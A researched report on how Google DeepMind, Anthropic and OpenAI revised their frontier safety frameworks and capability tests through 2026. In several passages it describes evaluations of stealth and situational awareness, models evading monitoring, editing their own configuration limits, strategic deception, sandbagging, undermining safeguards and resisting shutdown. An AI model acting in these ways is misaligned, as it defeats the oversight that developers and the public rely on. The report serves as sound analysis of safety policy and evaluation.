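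Google also sketched how a developer would decide which level applied. The developer could argue that the model did not meet the Level 1 threshold and so could not substantially undermine human control. If it couldn't show that, it could argue that its monitoring would catch the model. It would have to support this second argument with a control evaluation, in which a red team tests whether the safeguards hold against a model trying to get around them. If neither argument worked, the model would count as Level 2.

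The rule was demanding because the failure of both arguments would have been enough for Google to place a model at the higher level, without any proof that the model was dangerous. The arguments also had to hold "even if the model were trying" to undermine control, so a developer couldn't rely on the model's good behavior. But the sketch was advice to AI developers in general and an expectation about the future, and Google did not promise to apply it to its next model.

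Most capability thresholds describe something a model can do, but Level 1 also depends on what Google can rule out. A model could drop below Level 1 without changing if Google found a better way of testing it. Without a test, any model that was not obviously too weak would arguably have been at Level 1 already, so Google had a good reason to build a test quickly.

### Sixteen challenges

Google DeepMind researchers led by Mary Phuong published the tests in May 2025, about three months after version 2.0. They based the tests on an argument about what a misaligned model would need to cause severe harm inside a company or to its customers. As Google DeepMind later summarized it, the researchers expected the harm to come from sabotage of code, research, or decisions. A model would need basic situational awareness and stealth at the level of the best humans for all three. If it clearly lacks either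 ability, it cannot do severe harm in those ways, whatever its goals.

The team introduced eleven challenges for situational awareness and five for stealth. In the stealth challenges, the model must achieve a devious objective without raising suspicion. One of these, Strategic Rule Breaking, makes the model a customer support agent that must resolve as many tickets as possible while following certain rules. It can work faster by breaking the rules, but a separate system checks it occasionally and deducts points for violations. To get the best score, the model has to work out how the checks operate and break the rules when it is unlikely to be caught.

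The situational awareness challenges test whether a model understands its own circumstances well enough to change them. In Max Tokens, a configuration file severely limits how much the model can write at a time, but the task requires a longer answer. The model can succeed only by noticing the limit and editing the file.

The design makes it easier to rule a model out, because failing on either ability is enough. A model that is very aware of its situation but bad at hiding things would still be below the threshold. But the argument depends on how good the list of routes to harm is and on whether the evaluators drew out the model's full ability.

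The tests also don't match the threshold they are used for. Google defined Level 1 by the ability to get around basic oversight, while the researchers were interested in the stealth of a top human, which they thought severe harm would require. A model could get past a simple monitor and still fall well short of that. If Google sets the pass mark according to the researchers' argument, a low score is good evidence against severe sabotage but weaker evidence that the model is below Level 1 as written.

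### "Intended for illustration only"

In February 2025, Google called its approach to deceptive alignment "industry leading", but it greatly weakened that approach later that year. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025), published on September 22, kept the definitions of both levels but described them as "exploratory and intended for illustration only". For this reason, Google set no risk acceptance criteria for either level. These criteria are the conditions a model must meet before the company considers it safe enough to release or develop further.

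The new version also weakened the wording on monitoring, which became "one possible mitigation" that "may be applied" in high-stakes internal uses. Google removed the sketch of the two arguments, the rule that placed a model at Level 2 when both failed, and the general sentence about putting development on hold. Version 3.0 would not have required Google to do anything even if it found that a model had reached Level 1 or Level 2.

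Google explained that it had moved the main protection elsewhere. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) described new protocols for the CCLs on machine learning research. They argued that a model at those levels would also pose misalignment risks, partly because companies would probably use it in their own AI development. Google now required a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before it deployed such a model widely inside the company. Earlier versions of the framework had tied that requirement to public releases. The change was an improvement because a model that sabotaged AI research would do so inside the company, possibly long before a public release.

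However, the research levels are a poor substitute for a stealth threshold in one respect, because Google changed what they measure. In 2024 the lower level covered a model that *could* greatly speed up AI research if a leading lab deployed it widely. In version 2.0 it covered one that "can or has been used" to speed up AI development, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0 narrowed this to a model that "has been used" to do so, and removed the numerical example.

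A company can check the new version of that level against its own records, and Google said it might use such records in addition to its tests. It might even base the alert on them instead of on test scores. No outsider is likely to put more effort into speeding up Google's research than Google does, so the usual worry that someone else will get more out of the model hardly applies. But a model reaches the threshold only after it has substantially accelerated AI progress. By then, the company must have used it widely for research, where a misaligned model could do the most damage. Google can still set the alert to go off earlier, and how much warning it gets depends entirely on where it sets it.

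### How Gemini 3 Pro scored, and what Google did with the score

Google ran the stealth and awareness tests on an early version of Gemini 3 Pro anyway, allowing 50 attempts and giving the model tools to help it plan. Google DeepMind reported that the model solved 3 of the 11 situational awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges. (Google put the number of stealth challenges at five in one passage and four in another, and gave results for four.) The scores were broadly similar to those of the earlier Gemini 2.5 models, with clear gains on two awareness challenges and a much lower score on one stealth challenge.

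Google concluded that the model had not reached Level 1, and ruled out Level 2 in one sentence because it is strictly higher. Google did not state how many challenges a model would have to solve to reach Level 1, so the report shows that 1 out of 4 was too few but not whether 2 or 3 would have been enough. It referred readers to the researchers' paper for details of the tests.

The result did affect one of Google's judgments. Outside testers had found that Gemini 3 Pro showed "a substantial propensity for strategic deception" in certain limited circumstances. Google's experts accepted that users might occasionally encounter such deception, but thought severe harm was very unlikely because the model was not capable enough of stealth and situational awareness. An officially illustrative test was therefore the main reason for not worrying about a troubling finding. This was a legitimate use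 of the test, since a model that tends to deceive but does it badly is less dangerous than one that does it well, but it would have been more convincing if Google had fixed a pass mark beforehand.

Gemini 3 Pro might also have scored low on purpose. This is called sandbagging, and OpenAI had made it a research category that April. Google searched the transcripts by hand and with automated checks and found no sandbagging, but in a number of cases Gemini 3 Pro recognized that it was in an artificial environment. In an easier version of Max Tokens, the model remarked that the task was probably testing whether it would modify its own constraints. In a stealth challenge with a secret goal, with two strikes against it, the model considered giving up the goal to avoid being stopped, then decided to try again.

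These searches rely on the model's written reasoning being honest. Google also checked this, rating 99.98% of transcripts as comprehensible and 99.85% as informative about the model's answer. It argued that it had given the model little incentive to write misleading thoughts because, with minor exceptions, it did not base training rewards on the thoughts, except to penalize excessive length. This evidence is fairly good for a model at this level. It would be weaker for a model at Level 2, where by definition monitoring no longer works.

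### From a critical level to a tracked one

Google changed the threshold again on April 17, 2026, when Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) introduced Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs). These sit below the CCLs and mark abilities that could lead to "significant but not severe" harm. Google explained in a note added to the announcement by Flynn and colleagues that it wanted to spot less extreme risks sooner. It created one TCL for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and another for stealth and situational awareness, and combined misalignment and machine learning research into one risk area.

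Google defined the stealth TCL in almost the same words as Instrumental Reasoning Level 1. It replaced "work out" with "discover" in the part about details of the deployment setting, and kept the phrase about being unable to rule out a loss of human control. Google also dropped Level 2 from the new version and did not list the removal among the changes.

| Version | Threshold for undermining human control | What Google says follows |
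|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | None; misaligned AI is future work | Nothing yet |
| 2.0 (February 2025) | Instrumental Reasoning Levels 1 and 2 | Monitoring at Level 1; research into safeguards at Level 2 |
| 3.0 (September 2025) | The same two levels, for illustration | Monitoring "may be applied"; no conditions for release |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Stealth and situational awareness TCL | Regular risk assessments; conditions for release and for high-risk internal use |

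When a model reaches the TCL, Google will periodically assess the misalignment risk that remains after its safeguards. The assessments also cover internal use, especially for high-risk work such as building security systems or automating AI research. If Google finds the risk from internal use unacceptable, it will add safeguards such as monitoring the chain of thought. Google must also judge the remaining risk acceptable before it releases the model or uses it internally for high-risk work, but it can keep developing the model in the meantime. Google requires a full safety case only at a CCL.

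Unlike version 3.0, this version obliges Google to act if it finds that a model has reached the threshold. But Google can now accept the risk if it concludes that the model is "very unlikely to possess the propensities" needed for significant harm. This is a weaker condition than the one sketched in version 2.0 in 2025, which required an argument that held even for a hostile model. Google can now rely on evidence about whether a model would try to cause harm, which Hubinger had considered less reliable than evidence about what it can do.

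The main published criticism of this version is *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a 2026 post in Frontier Risk, a newsletter by staff of the research organization GovAI. The post welcomed the TCLs as good practice, because Google had previously tied most of its requirements to thresholds for severe harm. But it described the stealth TCL as arguably the most important one to get right, called its definition "notably vague", and said it was unclear which evaluations Google would use to decide whether a model had reached it.

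The author's praise applies better to biology than to misalignment. In biology, Google kept the CCL and added a lower threshold, which gives it an earlier warning. For stealth, Google reclassified an existing critical level as a tracked one and removed the level above it. The CCLs on machine learning research are now the only ones that cover severe misalignment risk. If a model became very good at concealment before it substantially accelerated Google's research, only the TCL would apply.

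The complaint about missing evaluations is justified too. Google wrote that it would use warning-sign evaluations to measure how close a model was to a TCL, as it does for CCLs, but it named none for stealth, although it could have cited its sixteen challenges from the year before. It also defined alert thresholds, which are set some distance below a level, only for CCLs. Google has explained its revisions in general terms, but it did not respond to such criticism by adding a pass mark or a list of tests to the framework.

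### Whether Google kept the promise

Google set no deadline for a stealth test. In version 2.0 it promised to define warning-sign evaluations for its CCLs, and it kept that promise for stealth. Its researchers published suitable tests within about three months, which is quick for an ability that nobody had a standard way of measuring. Google then ran the tests on a major model and published the scores.

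However, the threshold and the test were rarely in force together. From February to May 2025, Google had a threshold with a safeguard attached but no published test. It then had both for a little over four months, until version 3.0 made the threshold illustrative. For almost seven months after that, Google had a test but no obligation to act on the result. Since April 2026, a test result has had consequences again, but the framework no longer makes clear which test Google is to use.

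The terms "stealth" and "situational awareness" were in Google's definition before the researchers published their challenges, and the definition has hardly changed since, so it would be wrong to accuse Google of writing the threshold to suit the test. Its choice of which level to keep is more suspicious. Google kept the level that its challenges could address, named it after the two abilities they measure, and dropped the level for which it had neither run a test nor found a safeguard. The research threshold also shifted toward what Google can readily observe, from what a model could do to what it has already done.

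Google's biology results are a warning about how such revisions can affect the outcome. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off the biology alert under the older framework, and Google DeepMind could not at first rule out that the model had reached the CCL, but later did so. Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than that model on one set of biology questions and about the same on another, yet it did not set off the alert under version 3.0, which Google considered better calibrated to real harm. The new version may well be better calibrated, since an alert that goes off too early is of limited use, and Google kept its safeguards on regardless. But when the threshold and the model change together, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the alert stayed off because the model is safer or because the threshold is higher.

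The 2025 challenges were meant to rule out severe harm, while the stealth TCL covers harm that is significant but not severe. If Google reuses the challenges with the same pass mark, a model capable of significant harm could still be judged below the TCL. Google would need a lower pass mark or easier challenges, and would have to say which it had chosen.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, has a chapter on loss of control in which Google assesses the model against the CCLs and, separately, against the TCL. Google did this six months after the newsletter asked how it would assess that level, but in a report on one model and not in the framework that is supposed to govern all of them. The chapter also contains a broader assessment of loss-of-control risks, with its key assumptions, and an assessment of the model's alignment. Google found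 no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although parts of the work were becoming automated.

Google's example of a safeguard for the TCL is still chain-of-thought monitoring. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google DeepMind warned that the readability of a model's reasoning may be fragile, and that the safety benefits could disappear if a model began to reason less legibly. Level 2 was the threshold for a model that monitoring cannot catch, and the framework has had no replacement for it since April 2026.

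## October 2024 to May 2025: Anthropic withdraws the promise and reaches the next level

In September 2023 Anthropic had promised to have its ASL-4 tests ready before it trained a model past the first signs of ASL-3. On May 22, 2025, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under ASL-3 safeguards. By then it had revised its policy three times, and it had withdrawn the promise 52 days before the release. But it had described the next thresholds and run several tests against them, so people could reasonably disagree about how much of the original promise remained.

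### Version 2.0 replaces fixed tests with an argument

In version 2.0, which took effect on October 15, 2024, Anthropic stopped using "ASL" for models and kept the term for sets of safeguards. A separate list of capability thresholds determined which safeguards a model needed. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or to speed up AI progress dramatically.

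Anthropic removed self-copying from its list of thresholds. It explained that it had chosen this threshold partly to have something in place while it worked out what to worry about, and that it no longer thought the ability called for ASL-3 safeguards at the level it had first set. It replaced the threshold with a checkpoint, which a model reaches when it can do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic would then run more tests on the model and prepare its safeguards faster. The self-copying tasks had been the only ASL-3 test with a published pass mark, and passing them would no longer require Anthropic to fulfill its ASL-4 promise.

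For the remaining thresholds, Anthropic no longer specified its tests in advance. Instead, it had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each threshold. It had to identify the most likely routes to harm and run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the skills those routes required. It also had to show that people with a realistic attacker's resources could not get useful results, even from a version without safety training, and forecast informally how much the results might improve before the next round of tests. If it couldn't make this case, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

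In one respect this was stricter than the 2023 policy, which allowed a model to go ahead if it did not trigger the listed tests, even if those tests had become a poor guide. But Anthropic now judged whether its own case was convincing. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust received the report but did not have to approve it.

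Anthropic said it made the change because tests written in advance may miss new risks or trigger too early, and because its best tests changed so often that having the board approve each one was impractical. These are good reasons not to fix a test permanently, but weaker reasons not to publish a provisional test with a pass mark, which the company could replace later if it explained why. Setting the pass mark before the score is known is useful because nobody can adjust it to suit the result.

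Anthropic also dropped the sixfold buffer between the trigger and the dangerous level, because it did not think the science of evaluations was mature enough to set the size of one. It still required new tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute, but it lengthened the alternative interval from three months to six, saying that three months had left its teams too little time to improve their methods. Without a fixed buffer, Anthropic has to rely more on its forecast. If a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute and Anthropic clears it at 200, the next compulsory test may not come until 800. Anthropic should refuse to clear the model at 200 if it expects the next fourfold increase to take it over the threshold, but under version 2.0 this depends on an informal estimate. The Responsible Scaling Officer could also order an earlier test.

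Version 2.0 kept part of the 2023 promise. Anthropic wrote that it was working on the thresholds that would require ASL-4 safeguards and would add them to the policy. It would assess any model past the ASL-3 thresholds against the new ones before deploying it, which would require some kind of test. But it no longer promised to define the tests ahead of time, and the deadline had moved from training to deployment. One passage also made further training conditional on the assessment, though a footnote treated ASL-3 security alone as enough to continue training. Under the 2023 wording, Anthropic would have known how to recognize the warning signs of an ASL-4 model before it could train one by accident.

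The changelog for version 2.0 covers the fixed tests, the buffer and the checkpoint, but not the ASL-4 promise. Anthropic committed in the same document to record any differences between versions in a changelog, but described this one as listing only the most notable changes.

Two other revisions made a halt less likely. If the ASL-3 safeguards were late, Anthropic could use interim measures that gave the same assurance, and it expected that it would rarely need stronger measures, such as deleting a model's weights. It would still pause the training of equally capable models until the required security was in place. A new footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without comparable protections. In 2023 it had written that dangerous models at other companies would not justify dangerous models of its own. If it used the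 new exception, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to regulate.

### Version 2.1 adds thresholds and withdraws the tests

Anthropic added the missing thresholds in version 2.1, which took effect on March 31, 2025. It renamed the existing weapons threshold CBRN-3, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and set CBRN-4 above it. A model reaches CBRN-4 when it can substantially improve the weapons development of a moderately resourced state program. Such a model would let a team with the skills of recent biology PhD graduates approximate a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team.

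Anthropic also split the threshold for AI research in two. AI R&D-4 is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. AI R&D-5 is the ability to cause a dramatic acceleration, which Anthropic defined as two years of normal progress in one. It estimated that from 2018 to 2024, the computing power used to train leading models grew 4.2-fold a year, more efficient methods contributed a further factor of 2.8, and improvements made after the main training contributed another factor of 3. Together, these give growth in effective compute of about 35-fold a year, so two years of normal progress is 35², or roughly 1,000-fold.

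AI R&D-5 is therefore a very high threshold. If computing power kept growing 4.2-fold a year, better methods of all kinds would have to contribute a factor of about 240 in a single year to reach it, compared with the usual 8.4 (2.8 × 3). It is also hard to test for, because Anthropic defined it by the growth of the world's most capable model, which might belong to another company.

The numbers in these names do not always match the safety levels. AI R&D-4 requires the ASL-3 Security Standard and an affirmative case that Anthropic has dealt with the risks from models pursuing misaligned goals. AI R&D-5 requires at least ASL-4 security. Anthropic expected CBRN-4 to require the ASL-4 standards for both security and deployment, but it had not written either and planned to describe them in a future update.

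Anthropic wrote in the changelog on the last page, under the heading "Iterative Commitment", that it would no longer promise to have the next level's evaluations defined by the time it developed models at the level below. It considered the old approach unnecessarily complex because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". The entry begins with a new promise to reconsider all the thresholds whenever Anthropic upgrades its safeguards.

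The premise is sound. A model might be close to CBRN-4 and far from AI R&D-4, which would make the term "ASL-4 model" confusing. But this does not explain why Anthropic had to withdraw its promise of tests. It could have made the promise separately for each threshold, for example by promising to publish a test for CBRN-4 before any model reached CBRN-3. In the same version, it did almost exactly this for safeguards, promising to describe the ones required at each threshold before it trained or deployed a model that reached it. The reasons it had given in October, that good tests change quickly and board approval is slow, are a better defense of the withdrawal and closer to its 2026 argument that it could not yet specify its evaluations in detail beforehand.

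The new promise is weaker. Anthropic must still add any thresholds for which the upgraded safeguards would be insufficient, but it can do so in parallel with the upgrade. It may therefore still be defining the next threshold while it prepares to release a model that might already have crossed it. In this case, CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5 were already in the policy seven weeks before the first upgrade.

### A last change before the ASL-3 release

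On May 14, 2025, eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 Security Standard in version 2.2. The standard had covered theft by the company's own employees, except for highly sophisticated insiders controlled by a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, meaning anyone who has access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access to them.

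Anthropic argued that the danger at CBRN-3 comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this is more likely to result from a general way around the safeguards than from theft of the model. It added that few employees could carry out such a theft. This argument about likelihood is reasonable, although a single thief could publish the weights and give everyone an unguarded copy. The timing is harder to defend, because Anthropic relaxed a requirement just before it first had to meet it. Anyone who read the announcement that Opus 4 met the ASL-3 standard had to know about version 2.2 to understand which standard that was.

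Anthropic then applied the ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without having shown that they were necessary. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 explains that the company had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed CBRN-3 but could no longer rule it out. It calls the safeguards precautionary and provisional. They included classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check the model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content about weapons. Sonnet 4 stayed under ASL-2.

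The most informative test was a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, while those who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had decided beforehand that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 would add significant risk. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but Anthropic judged it too close to that limit to rule out the danger. It did not consider Sonnet 4's ratio of 1.7 too close. Opus 4 also scored 0.83 on one of two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treated as a sign that a model had reached the threshold.

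In this case the threshold clearly changed what the company did. Anthropic had a test with cutoff scores chosen in advance, a rule for doubtful results, and safeguards ready to use. It interpreted a borderline score cautiously, even though it expected ASL-3 security alone to occupy roughly 5 to 10% of its employees.

### Ruling out the next thresholds

The policy also required Anthropic to show that Opus 4 was far enough below the thresholds that ASL-3 safeguards could not cover. A failure here would have been much more expensive. Anthropic would have had to treat the model as past CBRN-4, and it had not written the safeguards for that. Anthropic reported that it could "confidently rule out ASL-4 capabilities". These are the main tests it relied on:

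| Test | Mark for ruling the threshold out | Result for Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Creative biology questions | None; a score like that of Claude Sonnet 3.7 (0.41) counts as weak evidence | 0.45 |
| Six computational biology tasks | A lower bound for each task | Clearly below the bound on four |
| Two days of conversations with one biosecurity expert | None; the expert's written judgment | Some help in at least one place, but unlikely to help experts to a substantially concerning degree |
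| Scaled-down AI research projects | 0.6 | 0.355 |
| Survey of Anthropic's own technical staff | Under half think it could replace a junior researcher, and the median estimate of its productivity boost is below 3x | 0 of 4 think so |

The biology tests, which concern CBRN-4, are the weaker group. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, wrote the creative questions about engineering harmless organisms, and its researchers expected human experts to score about 10%. Models had already far exceeded that, so Anthropic compared Opus 4 with its earlier model, Sonnet 3.7. Such a comparison can miss a gradual rise. If every new model scored 10% higher than the last, each would look much like its predecessor, yet scores would double in a little over seven generations. Anthropic acknowledged this and did not count the test as strong evidence.

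The expert's report also gave no fixed mark. Anthropic based its conclusion on Opus 4 being about as capable as a version of Sonnet 3.7 that it had already judged to be far from the threshold. Only the computational tasks had numerical bounds. Half of the two new models' outputs exceeded the lower bound on one task, and a substantial number did on another. Anthropic attributed some high scores to leaked data, because the models could find answers in the scientific literature or had learned them in training. It planned to improve the test.

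The conclusion may well have been correct. Every participant in the weapons-planning trial still made critical errors. That also counts against the idea that the model could raise a competent team to the level of a state program, although such a team would catch mistakes that beginners miss. But "confidently" is a strong word for a judgment based on a test without a threshold, a test with leaked answers, and one expert's opinion. Anthropic called its own work on the dangers at this level preliminary. It kept some of its biology thresholds and results secret but shared its complete assessment with outside testing partners, who may have seen better evidence than the public did.

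The evidence on AI research was better. The scaled-down projects resembled the work of Anthropic's researchers, and the company had set 0.6 as the score below which it could rule out AI R&D-4. It called this threshold "pre-committed", though the number is not in version 2.1 of the policy. Opus 4 would have had to score about 70% higher to reach it. Oddly, the older Sonnet 3.7 had scored higher than Opus 4, at 0.440. Anthropic suspected that its prompts and settings suited the older model better, in which case the test underestimated Opus 4. Barnett and Thiergart warned about this problem, but Opus 4 was probably far enough below the threshold that some error would not have changed the result.

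Anthropic also used a suite of engineering challenges, with mixed results. Opus 4 made one piece of code run almost 73 times faster, a record for the test, but stayed below the mark on the test's hardest version. When asked to speed up the training of a small language model, it averaged a 3.0-fold speedup, compared with an expert's 4-fold. The compiler it wrote passed 64% of the basic tests and 9% of the advanced ones, short of the required 90%. In one run, it beat the mark on an easier version of a task that involved training a simulated four-legged robot. Anthropic did not state how many of these challenges a model would have to pass before the suite counted as a warning.

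The survey was small, but it provides some evidence. If half of the company's researchers had believed that Opus 4 could replace a junior colleague, there would have been only about a 6% chance that four chosen at random would all say no. However, the four were probably not a random sample, and they were judging their own employer's product. Anthropic also did not report their median estimate of the productivity boost, which was the other half of the criterion.

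Opus 4 had meanwhile passed one of the two tests for the autonomy checkpoint. In that test, a model must write an efficient program to remove near-duplicate lines from a file. Anthropic had set the mark at success in 20% of attempts, and Opus 4 succeeded in 33%, so the company stopped using the test to rule models out. Opus 4 did not pass the other test, solving an average of 16.6 out of 42 difficult software problems when it needed more than 21. Anthropic had written that staying below the checkpoint would be enough to rule out both AI research thresholds. Since the results were split, Anthropic was right to run the harder tests as well.

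### Were these the tests promised in 2023?

A test gives warning only if a particular result, fixed in advance, triggers a response. The AI research projects come close to meeting this condition. Their threshold score was conservative, and a higher score would have led to closer scrutiny. Anthropic had also tuned the prompts for Sonnet 3.7, so it seems to have had the test early. The biology tests do not meet the condition, except perhaps for the computational tasks. No published score on the creative questions would have triggered a response, nor would any particular finding by the expert.

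Outsiders also cannot tell whether the tests existed by the 2023 deadline. Anthropic tested versions of Opus 4 throughout its training, but it did not publish when it first became concerned about ASL-3 or which of the harder tests it had by then. It published the tests together with the results, so anyone who thought a mark was too high or a test was missing could object only once the model was finished.

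### The argument over Opus 4

On the day of the release, Obsolete reported that Anthropic might have abandoned one of its earliest promises, because its latest policy did not publicly define ASL-4. Before publication, a company spokesperson had called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had changed the meaning of the levels. After publication, Anthropic told Obsolete that the current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete added this to the article but maintained that the original promise had also covered warning-sign evaluations and that these were missing.

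The accusation spread to AI safety forums. Evan Hubinger, who had defended the policy there in 2023, replied in his own name. He now led the Anthropic team that reviews and criticizes the company's capability reports. Hubinger called the accusation false, saying that Anthropic had clearly specified CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4 and had tested Opus 4 for both before releasing it. The forum participant who had repeated Obsolete's claim apologized and retracted it. Obsolete's reporter then answered Hubinger by quoting the 2023 policy, in which Anthropic had committed to defining evaluations, and other participants pointed to the changelog entry in which Anthropic withdrew that commitment. One of them argued that if Anthropic could drop a commitment when it saw fit, readers should treat the policy as a statement of present intentions.

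Both sides were right about different parts of the promise. Obsolete's claim that ASL-4 had no definition was wrong if "ASL-4" means a level of ability, as Anthropic had often used the term in 2023. It was largely right if the term means a set of safeguards, the only official meaning since October 2024. Anthropic's only written description of those safeguards was that ASL-4 security should protect the weights from theft by state-level attackers. Hubinger was right about the thresholds and right that Anthropic had run tests, but he did not address the promise to define them in advance. His example of AI R&D-4 was also confusing because that threshold requires ASL-3 security, though Anthropic itself called it "ASL-4 autonomy" in the system card.

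| Part of the 2023 promise | State when Anthropic released Opus 4 |
|---|---|
| A description of the next level's capabilities | Delivered on March 31, 2025 |
| Warning-sign tests defined in advance | Withdrawn on March 31, 2025, after version 2.0 had already left them out |
| A stop in training until those tests exist | Dropped in version 2.0 |
| ASL-4 safeguards, promised in the 2023 announcement | Not written; now due before Anthropic trains or deploys a model that reaches the threshold |

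Whether Anthropic withdrew the tests before they were due depends on which revision counts. If version 2.0 ended the promise by leaving it out, Anthropic changed its policy in time and did not break the promise, because in October 2024 all its models were still under ASL-2 and it had announced no ASL-3 trigger. But in March 2025 it wrote that it had decided not to "maintain" the commitment, as though it were still in force. If the promise lasted until then, the answer is unclear. Anthropic trained Opus 4 partly on web pages from as late as March 2025, so training continued into that month or later, and an early version could have shown signs of ASL-3 before or after March 31.

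The withdrawal was public but easy to miss. Anthropic stated it plainly in the changelog of version 2.1 and repeated it in version 2.2, both before Opus 4. Obsolete found no explicit mention of the change on the web page where Anthropic summarizes its revisions, although a linked document comparing the two versions did discuss it. Obsolete's reporter was looking for the change but at first overlooked where Anthropic had disclosed it, and Obsolete had to correct its article.

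The spokesperson also denied that Anthropic could update its commitments at any time, saying that changes required board approval and consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But Anthropic had withdrawn this promise before the first ASL-3 release despite those requirements. It would have lost little by keeping the promise for AI research, where it already had a usable test and a cutoff score. For biology, it would have had to publish a test it trusted or stop training until it had one.

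## April 2025 onward: OpenAI's research categories

On March 31, 2025, Anthropic kept its thresholds but withdrew its promise to define the next tests in advance. Fifteen days later OpenAI took the opposite approach, requiring a danger to be testable before it could have a threshold. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has thresholds for three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. It lists five others as Research Categories, which OpenAI promised to study. One of the five, long-range autonomy, led to a dispute in February 2026 over whether OpenAI had broken its own rules, and OpenAI had no reliable test to settle it.

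### Five criteria for a threshold

OpenAI calls a danger a Tracked Category if it tests its major models for it and prepares safeguards for when a model crosses a threshold. To qualify, a danger must meet five criteria:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a chain of causes by which advanced AI would lead to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or borrow tests of abilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
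- Severe: in a believable scenario, thousands of people die or suffer grave injury, or the damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars.
- Net new: nobody could cause the harm in the same way, on the same scale or at the same cost with the tools of 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to remedy it.

Unlike the other criteria, measurability depends on what evaluators know how to do as well as on the danger itself. A capability could threaten thousands of lives and still go untracked because nobody can test for it.

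OpenAI left it unclear how strict this requirement is. Under the framework, a danger qualifies if OpenAI "can construct or adopt" suitable tests, so the tests need not exist yet. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the new version, describes the Tracked Categories as areas with "mature evaluations", a much stricter standard. One of the tracked thresholds would also be hard to measure in time. A model is Critical for self-improvement if it works as a superhuman research scientist, or if, for several months, it produces a new generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024. OpenAI calls the second sign a lagging indicator, and research would have been running at five times its 2024 speed for months before anyone could confirm it.

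Requiring thresholds to be measurable is defensible, because a threshold that no test can detect may reassure people without protecting them, and a company that admits it cannot measure something is at least being candid. But OpenAI could have kept the threshold and added a rule for the period before a test existed. Anthropic had done this in October 2024, when it decided to treat a model as over a threshold unless it could make a convincing case that the model was below it. Without a threshold, the lack of a test delays nothing, so OpenAI has little commercial reason to build one quickly.

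### What became of model autonomy

In December 2023, OpenAI had defined its tracked categories before developing the tests for them. It promised to build and keep improving evaluations for these categories, and to report each model's risk level before and after safeguards. One of the categories was model autonomy, with levels from low to critical.

In 2025 OpenAI split model autonomy into three parts. AI self-improvement became a Tracked Category. Long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long plan without human direction, became a research category. So did autonomous replication and adaptation, which is roughly the self-copying that Anthropic had tested for in 2023. OpenAI said that self-improvement posed a distinct danger and needed different tests, and that the threat models for the other two (accounts of who or what would cause the harm, and how) were not yet mature.

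OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to the research list. It removed persuasion from the framework because it did not think political manipulation fit its definition of severe harm. It said it would instead deal with the problem through its usage policies and investigations of misuse.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz accepted that the parts of model autonomy were separate threats but strongly disliked the decision to stop tracking two of them. Autonomy was developing fast, and that same week researchers had published RepliBench, a benchmark on which models were already close to autonomous replication. This objection is strong if "measurable" means that there is a test OpenAI can adopt, since RepliBench was one. It is weaker against OpenAI's stated reason, because a benchmark can show that a model can copy itself without showing how the copies would kill thousands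 of people. Mowshowitz found the change acceptable for nuclear weapons.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, mentions the Research Categories among the less central changes. The post praises OpenAI for dropping the first version's approach to misuse, which it describes as deeply confused. Its doubts are mainly about security. It calls for OpenAI to say which attackers it plans to withstand, to report security incidents, and perhaps to make it really hard even for staff to download a model's weights.

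### Five dangers and their "potential responses"

For each Research Category, OpenAI gave a definition and what it called a potential response.

| Research Category | What the model does or could do | Potential response |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range Autonomy | Carries out a long series of actions without human direction, enough to realize a High-level threat such as a cyberattack | Require a safeguards report on misalignment if the model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category; decide on further measures later |
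| Sandbagging | Performs very differently in tests than in real use, so that the tests are no longer valid | Find a way of testing that overcomes this, or assume a cautious upper bound for the true score |
| Autonomous Replication and Adaptation | Survives, copies itself, resists shutdown, gathers resources and commits crimes that add up to severe harm, without using abilities from the Tracked Categories | Make it a Tracked Category |
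| Undermining Safeguards | Works against its safeguards, for example by deceiving people, colluding with AI overseers or planting flaws in safety code | If the model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category, require safeguards that hold up against this |
| Nuclear and Radiological | Meaningfully helps someone create a radiological threat, or enables or speeds up a nuclear one, without detection | Strengthen safeguards and consider further steps with the US government |

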